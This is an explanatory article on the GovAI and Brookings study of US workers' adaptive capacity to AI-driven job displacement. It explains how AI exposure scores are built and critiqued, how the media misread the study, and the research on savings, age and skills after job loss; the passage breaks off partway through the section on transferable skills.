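# How well US workers could adapt if AI displaced them: the GovAI and Brookings study

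## What the study asked and how it was reported

If artificial intelligence (AI) displaces workers, some will move into new work without much trouble and others will struggle for years. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, tried to estimate which workers would have the harder time. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on how well their workers could get through a job loss. They then compared those scores with an existing measure of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up.

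Their answer comes down to three numbers. About 37.1 million Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score in the upper half for ability to adapt, and 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. (The remaining 4.5 million or so fall in between.)

Highly exposed workers are, on the whole, better placed than other workers to recover from losing a job. Of the 37.1 million such workers, 26.5 million are in the upper half for adaptability, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce in the sample, are in the bottom quarter. If exposure and adaptability were unrelated, about 18.6 million would be in the upper half and about 9.3 million in the bottom quarter.

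Since at least 2018, researchers had estimated AI exposure with different methods and kept finding it highest in better-paid occupations that require education beyond high school. Manning and Aguirre thought it hasty to conclude from this that lawyers and programmers have the most to lose. Exposure studies leave out workers' savings, age, skills and location, which decades of research on layoffs had linked to how badly people fare afterwards. The new study combines the two bodies of research.

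### The terms

*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could help a person do much faster. For receptionists, it is 58%. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues devised the measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) and chose not to separate tasks where AI would assist a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

*Displacement* means losing a job involuntarily because the employer no longer needs the work. A firm displaces its payroll clerk if it buys payroll software and lets her go, but not if it fires her for missing shifts.

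*Adaptive capacity* is workers' ability to get through a job loss and into new work with limited harm. Manning and Aguirre estimate it for each occupation from the savings its workers can draw on quickly, how well its skills carry over to other occupations, how dense the job market is where its workers live, and how many of them are 55 or older. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study published by the think tank Brookings, compares two computer network architects. One is 30, has varied experience and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The first would probably recover more easily, but both get the same score because the index rates occupations, not individuals.

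The adaptive capacity score is a *percentile*, or a position in a ranking. General office clerks score 22 out of 100, which means the average office clerk has more adaptive capacity than about 22% of US workers. The score doesn't measure how much money workers would lose or how many months they would be out of work if they lost their jobs. Because it is relative, it would barely change if everyone's savings doubled.

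A *quartile* is a quarter of a ranking. Manning and Aguirre count workers rather than occupations, so the top quartile for exposure holds roughly a quarter of the workers in the sample. It starts at an exposure score of 46% and includes insurance claims clerks, who score 54%. "Highly exposed" refers to this quarter throughout.

A *vulnerable occupation* is one in the top quartile for exposure and the bottom quartile for adaptive capacity. General office clerks qualify, with an exposure of 50%. Interpreters and translators have a far higher exposure, at 82%, but don't qualify because their adaptive capacity score of 29 is just above the cutoff. The figure of 6.1 million therefore depends on the choice of cutoffs, and people just outside them are in much the same position as people just inside.

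### "At risk" of what?

The study reached a wide audience through an interactive feature by Kevin Schaul and Shira Ovide in the Washington Post in March 2026. They opened by describing both web designers and secretaries as more at risk than janitors. This is true of exposure, since AI could speed up more of a web designer's or a secretary's work than of a janitor's. But the two office jobs are near opposite ends of the adaptability ranking, with web designers at 100 and secretaries at 14. Readers who saw only the opening would miss this difference, which is Manning and Aguirre's main finding.

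Schaul and Ovide charted both exposure and adaptability. FlowingData (2026), a data visualization website, picked up the distinction the next day and commented that a highly exposed job may simply change: "You might just have new responsibilities and use the tools more." The same post ended with a joke that its author might "have a few years left", since "other mathematical science occupations" score well on adaptability. The joke shows how easily readers can mistake the adaptability index for a forecast of how long a job will last. That occupation's exposure is 66%, well inside the top quartile, and its adaptability score of 99 measures only how well its workers could adapt if they lost their jobs.

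Other outlets equated exposure with a risk of job loss. CBS News, in *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*, described highly exposed employees as those "most at risk of losing their jobs". Route Fifty, which covers state and local government, wrote in *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* of workers "who are highly exposed to AI and so risk job loss". It also quoted the Brookings summary's description of lawyers and software developers as "highly threatened by AI automation" as if this were Manning and colleagues' own view, but the summary attributes it to other observers.

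The 70% figure has also been misread. It is the share of highly exposed workers who are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity (26.5 million out of 37.1 million, or 71%). CBS News reported that roughly 70% of exposed workers could probably move to a new job with comparable earnings, but Manning and Aguirre did not estimate what anyone would earn in their next job. About half of all workers are above the median by definition, however well or badly displaced workers fare, so the informative result is that the share is 71% rather than 50%. The Brookings summary is partly responsible for such misreadings because it lists as a key point that the 6.1 million "lack adaptive capacity", which sounds absolute. The study found that these workers' occupations rank low compared with others.

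### Why the authors do not predict job losses

Manning and Aguirre state that predicting displacement is "beyond the scope of this paper". They call an occupation vulnerable if losing a job in it would probably be costly, regardless of how likely that loss is. They know of no strong measure for predicting whether many people in an occupation will lose their jobs. At best, they write, exposure may often be necessary for AI to displace workers, but it is not enough on its own.

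Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, had made the same distinction his main comment on an earlier draft. His *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025) gives two reasons for it.

Demand for two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can change differently, depending on whether AI affects all of their tasks moderately or a few of them heavily. Automatic switching took over essentially everything that telephone operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. Software that files an economist's expense reports takes over a small part of the job. The economist spends the freed time on other tasks and gets more done, so demand for economists may hold steady or even rise. Papanikolaou cites his own research with three colleagues on firms that adopted AI. High-wage occupations were the most exposed, but relative demand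 for them still rose modestly after adoption.

His other reason is that an occupation can do well while the people already in it do badly. In a study of US workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010, Papanikolaou and different colleagues looked at technologies that raised demand for an occupation. Newcomers to those occupations earned more, but workers already there earned somewhat less on average, in large part because some lost their jobs and took large pay cuts. Those workers may have lacked the skills the new technology required.

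The first of these points means that neither 37.1 million nor 6.1 million is an estimate of expected layoffs. But the second makes the study's question more important, because AI could displace people even in occupations that it causes to grow. Counting the jobs in each occupation would not show this displacement.

### From workshop draft to newspaper

The draft that Papanikolaou discussed was part of a workshop on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit that circulates much of the new research in US economics, held the workshop at Stanford University on September 18 and 19, 2025. Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson organized it, with support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft. Papanikolaou's written comments followed on September 27.

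Manning and Aguirre's paper, under its present title, is dated January 9, 2026, and the NBER distributes it as working paper 34705. Brookings published a summary on January 21, which Manning and Aguirre wrote with Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, the think tank's program on cities and regions, and Shriya Methkupally, a senior research assistant there. In it, they also reported that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women. By the following week, Route Fifty had interviewed Manning and Muro and published its story.

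The Post's interactive came out on March 16, almost eight weeks after the summary. In it, Schaul and Ovide charted estimates that GovAI and Brookings had already published, but people who first heard of the study in March sometimes date the finding to that month. The date matters when comparing the study with employment figures from 2026. The estimates rest on even older data. The surveys of workers' savings, for example, date from 2022 to 2024.

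A version of the study also appears as chapter 8 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press). The abstract of Manning and Aguirre's chapter gives lower counts, with 3.3 million vulnerable workers instead of 6.1 million. Brookings and news outlets used the higher January figures.

### Who the authors are

GovAI says its central concern is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, though it also supports work on unemployment and inequality. Allan Dafoe, then a professor of international politics at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Brookings is much older and larger, and its audience includes officials who design and fund programs for displaced workers. The summary's authors address those officials directly and suggest that they concentrate on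 workers with the weakest adaptive capacity.

Manning is a senior research fellow at GovAI and also has a non-resident post at the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy organization. He previously did research at OpenAI and worked on a randomized trial of a guaranteed income, according to GovAI's profile page, *Sam Manning*. Aguirre is a research assistant at GovAI and is affiliated with the University of São Paulo.

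Manning helped create both the new index and the exposure scores that the study compares it with. The scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which he wrote with three other researchers. He and two of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Manning and Aguirre declare no conflicts of interest, and other researchers use the same scores widely. Still, the three headline numbers depend on those scores as much as on the new index. Workers in an occupation count toward the 37.1 million only if Eloundou and colleagues rated enough of its tasks as ones that AI could speed up, and they made those ratings in 2023, with the language models of that time in mind.

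## How exposure to AI is scored

The exposure scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used for *GPTs are GPTs* lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, such as online merchants e-mailing customers to confirm their orders. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped.

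Each task gets one of three labels:

- E0 (no exposure): an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. Cleaning and repairing factory equipment is E0 because most of the work takes hands.
- E1 (direct exposure): an LLM could halve the time on its own, through an interface like ChatGPT. Translating a text is E1.
- E2 (exposure with added software): an LLM would not be enough on its own, but software built on top of it could halve the time. The examples include a program that suggests live replies to customer service agents.

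Raters also had a label for tasks that require the AI to handle images, but Eloundou and colleagues count these as E2.

An occupation's score is E1 + 0.5 × E2, where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with those labels. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight, of which four are E1, four are E2 and two are E0. Its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%.

AI could speed up eight of those ten tasks, though, not six. E2 tasks count for half because someone would first have to invest in the extra software. So calling exposure a share of tasks is a simplification. Receptionists' score of 58% could mean that AI can speed up 58% of their tasks (if all of those are E1), all of their tasks (if most are E2), or any share in between. An occupation with only E2 tasks would score 50%, which is enough to count as highly exposed in Manning and Aguirre's study, even though an LLM alone couldn't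 halve the time for any of the work.

In some of their results, Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O\*NET classes as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and in others they weight all tasks equally. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures, the version published in *Science* in 2024 uses equal weights. The choice seems to matter little, since Eloundou and colleagues also tried weighting tasks by their importance to the job and got much the same findings. They acknowledge, though, that ignoring importance produces some oddities, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

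### Who did the labeling

People and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, labeled the tasks separately. The human raters were the researchers, who handled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. These raters knew what LLMs could do but had no special knowledge of most of the occupations. They often didn't know which occupation they were rating, because they labeled general activities that several occupations share. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant and a casino cashier who handles cash in person. GPT-4, by contrast, saw each task together with its occupation.

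The two sets of labels agree only moderately. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same score to about 66% of tasks. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but that is not far above chance. Each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would have agreed on roughly 75% of tasks if they had picked the E1 tasks at random. Their scores are closer when averaged over whole occupations, since some of the disagreements cancel out. Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their main results but warn against treating either set as the truth.

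Manning and Aguirre give the formula but don't specify whose labels they used. They probably used the human raters' labels, because their score of 82% for interpreters and translators matches the 82.4% those labels give when all tasks are weighted equally. If so, the score is based on raters putting 76.5% of the tasks in E1, which leaves about 12% in E2 and 12% in E0.

### Half credit for software that may not exist

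The exposure scores depend heavily on the weight of 0.5. In the *Science* version, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that LLMs with only a simple interface could affect more than half of the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. The figure rises to just over 46% when they include software that people have built or probably will build around LLMs.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used GPT-4's labels to recalculate the scores with different weights for E2 tasks. With zero weight, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above 50%. With the usual half weight, the number is 36.2 million, and with full weight it is 74.1 million. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit one wants to give today to a speed-up that would need further software.

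Manning and Aguirre's count of 37.1 million highly exposed workers would be roughly the same with any weight, but only because they take the top quarter of the workforce. A different weight would change which occupations are in that quarter, and could change the number of vulnerable workers. A lower weight would move occupations with many E1 tasks, such as interpreting, up the ranking and move those whose scores come mainly from E2 down.

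### How well the scores match actual use

Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of roughly 0.67 between occupations' exposure scores and workers' adoption of AI, from a 2024 study by Bick and colleagues. Exposure accounts for a little under half of the variation in adoption between occupations (0.67 squared is 0.45). That is a respectable result for scores that raters based only on task descriptions, but people in many occupations could still use AI much more or much less than their scores suggest.

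In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure called *observed exposure*, based partly on how people use Claude. A task counts only if GPT-4 had rated it E1 or E2 in 2023 and it appears at least 100 times in a sample of work-related Claude traffic. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks where Claude assists them get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

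The results are far below what the 2023 ratings would allow. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Raters had judged that an LLM alone could halve the time needed to authorize drug refills, for instance, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. They suggest legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks as reasons why use may lag. (For office and administrative occupations, they put the theoretical share at 90%, whereas Manning and Aguirre's average exposure for administrative support is 52.5%. The difference probably comes mostly from counting E2 tasks in full.)

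Observed exposure also ranks occupations differently. Human raters in 2023 put survey researchers, writers and interpreters at the top. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, with 75% coverage, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also near the top, with 67%. Three in ten workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage.

Observed exposure also matches official job forecasts slightly better than the original exposure scores do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that collects US employment data, projects how much each occupation will grow from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Anthropic found no such relationship for the original scores. But this compares exposure estimates with forecasts, not with actual changes in jobs.

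The 2023 labels are good at ruling out tasks like roofing but much worse at predicting which office tasks people will give to AI. Tasks rated E1 or E2 account for 97% of Claude use. E1 tasks alone account for 68%, although they make up only about 14% of all tasks. A few very popular tasks, such as coding, may explain much of this. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1 or E2 and compared those that passed Anthropic's usage threshold with those that didn't. When a used task was paired with an unused one, the used task had the higher 2023 score 54% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%.

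Observed exposure isn't an independent check either, because a task that GPT-4 rated E0 gets no credit however often people use Claude for it. The data also come from one company's customers, so they omit a lawyer who relies on a specialized legal product.

### What changed by late 2026

In 2023, the raters' instructions described an LLM that could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Summarizing a longer document, looking up current facts online and searching a company's files all counted as E2, because the LLM would have needed extra software to do them. AI agents in 2026 can browse the web, work in ordinary office programs and carry out a task in several steps. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) therefore rewords the labels so that E1 covers whatever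 such an agent can speed up with standard browser and workspace tools.

A task that moves from E2 to E1 counts twice as much. If all four E2 tasks in the invented occupation above moved to E1, its score would rise from 60% to 80%. For their November 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues had seven freely downloadable models rate all of O\*NET's tasks. Six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2, compared with GPT-4's 41%. The average task score fell from 0.35 to 0.31.

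Even the direction of that change depends on the instructions. Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news reports and research passages on what AI could do, and told them to break each task into steps and label it by the part that takes up most of the time. When they ran the same models without this material, the average rose to 0.47. Both versions used the 2026 labels.

Exposure scores, and the conclusions drawn from them, can also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate the same tasks using the 2023 rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate AI's effects on county labor markets, one model's ratings produced a significant negative effect and another's produced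 an insignificant positive one.

Changes in the scores for clerical work matter most for Manning and Aguirre's study. In one version of the November index, which Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude use, the score for paralegals rises from 53% to 86% and the score for court reporters falls from 96% to 21%. Office and administrative support drops well below its 2023 score, while scores rise for legal occupations and for business and financial ones. If clerical occupations left the top quarter for exposure, the study's count of 6.1 million vulnerable workers would shrink.

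There are good reasons not to expect this yet. The adjustment gives half the weight to the most cautious of the seven models and favors the kinds of work that Claude's users do. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do. All seven models are small by current standards and may underrate what larger ones can do. The comparison also uses GPT-4's labels from 2023, whereas Manning and Aguirre seem to have used the human labels. Customer service and data entry, two kinds of office work, are near the top of Anthropic's ranking.

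Other researchers score exposure by different criteria. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to score whether a leading LLM with typical tools could perform each task to a professional standard, which is closer to replacing the worker than halving the time a task takes. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Some occupations in the upper half on the original exposure score are in the lower half on this one, and vice versa.

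The 2023 scores are still widely used. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort every occupation into four levels from low to very high. BLS combined three measures of what AI could do in theory, including the one from *GPTs are GPTs*, with usage data from Anthropic and Microsoft. It warns that the theoretical measures assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that a high rating doesn't mean employment will decline. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that Eloundou and colleagues disclosed such limits from the start, but that people who reuse the scores don't always mention them.

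### Exposure and demand for workers

Papanikolaou's first objection to the study was that even a perfect exposure score would leave open whether employers will want fewer people. He bases this on a model he built with Menaka Hampole, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller (2025), in which a technology's effect on an occupation depends on three quantities.

The effect of a technology on demand for labor depends partly on average exposure. If the technology does part of most tasks, employers need fewer workers for the same output, as happened on farms after tractors arrived. The effect also depends on how concentrated the exposure is. Concentrated exposure does less harm to demand because workers can turn to their other tasks, as an economist can when a technology takes over expense reports. The third factor is the size of the productivity gain. Bigger gains raise demand for labor more widely,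 including in occupations that the technology affects only indirectly.

The exposure score is an average across an occupation's tasks, so it doesn't show how concentrated the exposure is. An occupation with six E1 tasks and four E0 tasks scores 60%, as does one with two E1 tasks and eight E2 tasks. Workers in the first occupation can shift their effort to the four tasks that AI barely affects, but workers in the second have no such tasks. Other things being equal, Hampole and colleagues' model implies that demand for workers would hold up better in the first.

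The researchers tested the model by matching what AI developers wrote in their resumes with O\*NET task descriptions. Higher average exposure reduced employment in an occupation, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset the decline. Firms that adopted AI had higher sales and profits and employed more people overall. But these were mostly large firms that were already productive, and some of their growth may have come from taking business from competitors, so their hiring is weak evidence that total employment will grow. It is also unclear how long the offset will last, because workers have fewer tasks to move to as AI agents take on more.

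Anthropic's report mentions a different possibility, from a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. If the parts of a job depend closely on one another, employment may not change until all of them are exposed to AI. In that case, moving from 40% to 60% exposure might not affect employment, and the last few tasks would matter most.

Manning and Aguirre largely accept Papanikolaou's point. They caution that exposure is not enough on its own to cause displacement and is at best "often" necessary for it. Child care, for example, has low exposure, but they note that displaced clerical workers might move into it in large numbers, which could make its existing workers more vulnerable.

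This reply deals with the charge that they are forecasting layoffs, but their results still depend on exposure, because an occupation counts as vulnerable only if its exposure score is at least 46%. That cutoff is useful only if more exposed workers are at least somewhat more likely to lose their jobs to AI. Hampole and colleagues' finding on average exposure supports this assumption, with other things held equal. But other factors can be large enough to reverse the effect, as they seem to have been for the high-wage occupations in their data.

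### Earlier forecasts

Past attempts to identify threatened jobs give little reason for confidence. Anthropic cites a prominent 2009 estimate by the economist Alan Blinder that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. Over the next decade, employment in most of those jobs grew at a healthy rate. BLS's occupational projections have usually got the direction right, but they have been only slightly more predictive than extending past trends.

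Ratings of which jobs machines could do have also changed as the technology has changed. In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of how easily computers could automate each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues found that, after accounting for other measures, the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated easier to automate tended to be less exposed to LLMs.

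## Four things that affect how workers fare after losing a job

While exposure scores describe tasks, the other half of the study describes the workers themselves. Manning and Aguirre could draw on decades of evidence for this half, because employers displace large numbers of workers even in good years. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, though some had had three years to find a job and others only a few weeks.

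These figures come from the Displaced Workers Survey, which the government runs every two years. According to Farber's *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath* (2015), interviewers ask whether people lost or left a job in the past three years because the company closed or moved, abolished their position or shift, or didn't have enough work. Quitting doesn't count, but Farber points out that the line between quitting and being laid off isn't always clear. A firm that wants fewer workers can hold down pay until some leave, and the people with the best alternatives may go first. The survey would miss them, and Farber says it is hard to measure how much this matters.

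Displaced workers' experiences vary widely. *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss* (Farber 2017) found that people who went from one full-time job to another took fairly small pay cuts on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. But after the 2007–2009 recession, many people who had lost jobs couldn't find full-time work, or any work. Manning and Aguirre review studies that use administrative records to follow workers for longer. These studies have found earnings losses that can last more than a decade, as well as higher death rates.

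Manning and Aguirre chose savings, age, transferable skills and the local job market because these help explain why some people recover better than others after losing a job, and because data on them already exist for hundreds of occupations.

### Savings

Savings could help people who lose a job in two ways. They could keep up a household's spending during the search, and they could lead to a better job, because someone with six months of expenses in the bank can turn down a bad offer that someone with no savings may have to take to pay the rent. There is strong evidence that savings protect spending, but only weak evidence that they lead to better jobs.

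Manning and Aguirre rely heavily on Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*. Economists already knew that unemployed people take longer to find work when benefits are higher. The usual explanation was that benefits reduce the reward for working. If a job pays $600 a week and benefits pay $300, taking the job brings in only $300 more. Raj Chetty argued that benefits also give cash to people who have run out of it, so they feel less pressure to find a job quickly. In his model, the effect of a higher benefit on how hard people search is

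∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

where s is search effort, b is the benefit, A is the person's assets and w is the wage in the next job. The term ∂s/∂A is the effect of an extra dollar with no strings attached. It is zero for people who can spread their money perfectly over good and bad times, and negative for people who live from one paycheck to the next. The term ∂s/∂w is positive because people search harder when a job pays more. It has a minus sign in front because a benefit reduces what they gain by working.

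If cash matters, higher benefits should prolong unemployment most among people who have little money. Chetty tested this on 4,560 spells of unemployment among men who claimed benefits, using survey data from 1985 to 2000. The median man had $128 in liquid wealth after subtracting unsecured debt (in 1990 dollars). In states and years with high benefits, 68% of the poorest quarter were still out of work after 15 weeks, compared with 55% where benefits were low. In the next quarter, the figures were 70% and 63%. In the richer half, the level of benefits made almost no difference.

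Chetty also looked at severance pay, which people keep however soon they find work. In a sample of 2,441 men, 75% of those who received it were still unemployed after ten weeks, compared with 68% of those who didn't. The difference came almost entirely from men who probably had little wealth, judging by their age, pay, education and marital status. Combining the two tests, he estimated that cash in hand accounts for about 60% of the effect of benefits on time out of work. Employers don't give severance pay at random, so Chetty didn't regard the severance results as conclusive. But he and the economists David Card and Andrea Weber also found that severance pay lengthened job searches in Austria, where a cutoff in the rules makes it easier to isolate the effect.

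So extra cash makes job searches longer. Chetty considers much of this delay a good thing, because people who could borrow freely would also have taken more time. But longer searches don't fit Manning and colleagues' description of highly exposed workers as having characteristics that help them with "finding new employment quickly". The Brookings summary also says Chetty showed that people with little wealth end up in worse jobs, but both of his tests measured how long people searched.

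Other researchers have looked at how much people earn in their next jobs. According to Manning and Aguirre's review, Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found that severance pay worth two months' earnings produced no economically meaningful gain in wages. *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality* (Nekoei and Weber, 2015) found a small gain from longer benefits. In Austria, people with a long enough work history could draw benefits for 39 weeks if they were at least 40 when they lost their job, but only 30 weeks if they were younger. Nekoei and Weber used records of 1.7 million job separations to compare people on either side of the age cutoff. Those with the longer benefits stayed jobless two days longer on average, and their next jobs paid 0.5% more.

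Nekoei and Weber say the effect is small because two effects work against each other. People who can afford to wait hold out for better-paid jobs, but their prospects get worse the longer they are out of work. The second effect can be larger, and a study in Germany found that longer benefits reduced wages. Across existing studies, wage effects tend to be worse where benefits prolonged unemployment more. None of this is direct evidence about savings, because people who find a job lose their benefits but keep their savings.

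The evidence on job security is somewhat better. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), whom Manning and Aguirre also cite, found that displacement reduced the probability of having a permanent job by 19% within a year and by 12% after five years. The drop was significantly smaller for people who received a lump sum, especially if they had been short of cash.

The evidence that savings cushion a job loss is even stronger. In a Danish study from the same review, households that lost income because of a job loss cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, and covered half of the rest with bank balances and other liquid assets. In the US, people with more liquid assets were less likely to get into financial distress after losing a job during the COVID-19 pandemic.

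Manning and Aguirre write that they focus on factors that may affect whether displaced workers find new jobs and what they earn in them. Savings have the weakest support of the four measures by that standard, and belong in the index mainly because they make a job loss easier to bear. This affects the study's main finding, because savings are also the measure most closely related to AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.59. Highly exposed workers score well partly because they have money, which doesn't necessarily mean they could find another good job.

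The index uses *net liquid wealth*, which is total wealth minus equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, and minus unsecured debt such as credit card balances. The data come from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a Census Bureau survey that Chetty also used. Manning and Aguirre pool the 2022, 2023 and 2024 panels, find the median net liquid wealth (W) for each occupation, and take log(max(W, 1)).

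The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. This is sensible because the first few thousand dollars probably matter most to someone who has just lost a paycheck. But the scale behaves oddly near zero, where going from $1 to $1,000 adds 6.9, more than the 4.6 added by going from $1,000 to $100,000. Because the formula replaces anything below $1 with $1, an occupation whose median worker owes $20,000 gets the same value as one whose median worker has nothing.

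The data are also limited for small occupations. An occupation needs only 15 SIPP respondents to be in the index, and the Census Bureau designed the survey to represent the population rather than each occupation. The definition, as written, doesn't subtract retirement accounts, although people in their forties usually pay a tax penalty to withdraw that money. The index also doesn't measure a partner's earnings. Chetty found that benefits affected job searches much more in one-earner families than in two-earner families.

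Chetty's evidence is also hard to apply to the index because it concerns similar people who get different amounts of cash, whereas the index compares occupations whose workers differ in many other ways. When Chetty compared richer and poorer people who had lost their jobs, he found no robust relationship between their wealth and their time out of work. People who save more may be more patient, for instance, or may be saving for a child's college tuition and be reluctant to spend the money on a long job search. An occupation's median savings therefore indicate roughly how much of a financial cushion its workers have, but not how their job searches would go.

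Papanikolaou also raised a concern about leaving out housing. He called this reasonable, since people can't quickly turn a house into cash and owning one may make it harder to move for work. But many households save mainly through their home, so he suggested also calculating a version that includes home equity. The main paper's list of alternative versions doesn't include such a version.

Chetty's results support leaving housing out of the wealth measure, at least for the first months after a job loss. He found no systematic link between home equity and how strongly unemployment benefits affected job searches, and he cites evidence that unemployed people have difficulty borrowing against their homes. Fewer than 5% of people sell their homes while unemployed. People with mortgages had higher incomes and more wealth than people without them, who were mostly renters, but they behaved as if they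 were shorter of cash. A measure that included housing would be more useful for judging how people cope over several years, when selling the house becomes a realistic option.

### Age

A payroll clerk who loses her job at 58 may have spent decades learning how one company works. Much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere, and if she retrains or moves to another city, she has only a few working years left to recover the cost.

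Manning and Aguirre cite Farber's finding that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be reemployed than those aged 35 to 44. They also cite studies in which older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones, and were less likely to retrain, relocate or switch occupations. (In the research on new technologies that Papanikolaou discusses, how much age mattered depended on the kind of technology.)

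Some of the gap in reemployment may be due to retirement. In January 2026, 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women among long-tenured displaced workers had left the labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). A 63-year-old who retires a year early with a good pension and one who gives up after a year of rejections both count as not reemployed, though the first is much better off.

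The evidence on younger workers is more mixed. One study in Manning and Aguirre's review found that young displaced men earned 18.3% less at first and still earned 9.1% less after five years. Bartal and colleagues (2025) found that losing a job hurts the youngest and oldest workers more than those in between.

Papanikolaou argues that young workers' losses should be taken seriously even if they find it easier to switch occupations, because most of their wealth is what they will earn in the future. People close to retirement have already earned most of what they ever will. Suppose a 25-year-old who earned $50,000 a year takes a job that pays 5% less and never makes up the difference. Ignoring raises and interest, he loses $100,000 over 40 years. A 60-year-old on the same salary who takes a 20% pay cut and retires at 65 loses $50,000. If the older worker never works again, though, he loses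 $250,000, so which of them loses more depends on whether he finds another job.

For age, the index uses only the share of an occupation's workers who are 55 or older, from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. The larger the share, the lower the occupation's score. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge the U-shaped pattern and the point about lifetime earnings, but chose this measure because the difficulties of older workers are better established.

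The age measure uses a single cutoff at 55, so a worker of 54 counts the same as one of 22. Two occupations in which 20% of workers are over 55 get the same value for age, even if everyone else is between 35 and 45 in one and under 25 in the other. If Bartal and colleagues are right, the occupation with the younger workers should score lower. Manning and Aguirre also tried versions that account for the share of workers under 25, and they report that their main findings largely hold across the alternatives they tested.

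Age is the only one of the four measures on which highly exposed occupations tend to do worse. Their share of older workers tends to be higher, which lowers their scores slightly, but the correlation is weak (0.15). Age and savings partly offset each other, because occupations with a larger share of older workers tend to have higher savings (a correlation of 0.25).

Older workers don't lose jobs more often than others, though. In Farber's figures, people in their twenties lose jobs most often, and the rates for people aged 40 to 49 and 50 to 64 are very similar.

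### Transferable skills

People who change occupations after losing a job stop using some of their skills. The more skills their old and new work share, the less their earnings fall. According to Manning and Aguirre's review, Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) found that earnings losses after displacement were 1% to 4% smaller for every 10-percentage-point increase in skill transferability.

Neffke and colleagues (2024) found that displaced workers who moved into more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would have earned if they had kept their jobs, while those who moved into less demanding occupations never did.

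Researchers often use education as a stand-in for skills, but studies disagree on whether better-educated workers fare better after losing a job. One study in the review found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20%, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, perhaps because the graduates' employers had invested more in firm-specific training. Another found smaller losses among the better educated. Manning and Aguirre instead compare occupations using the 2025 version of O\*NET, which rates how important various skills and work activities are in each one.

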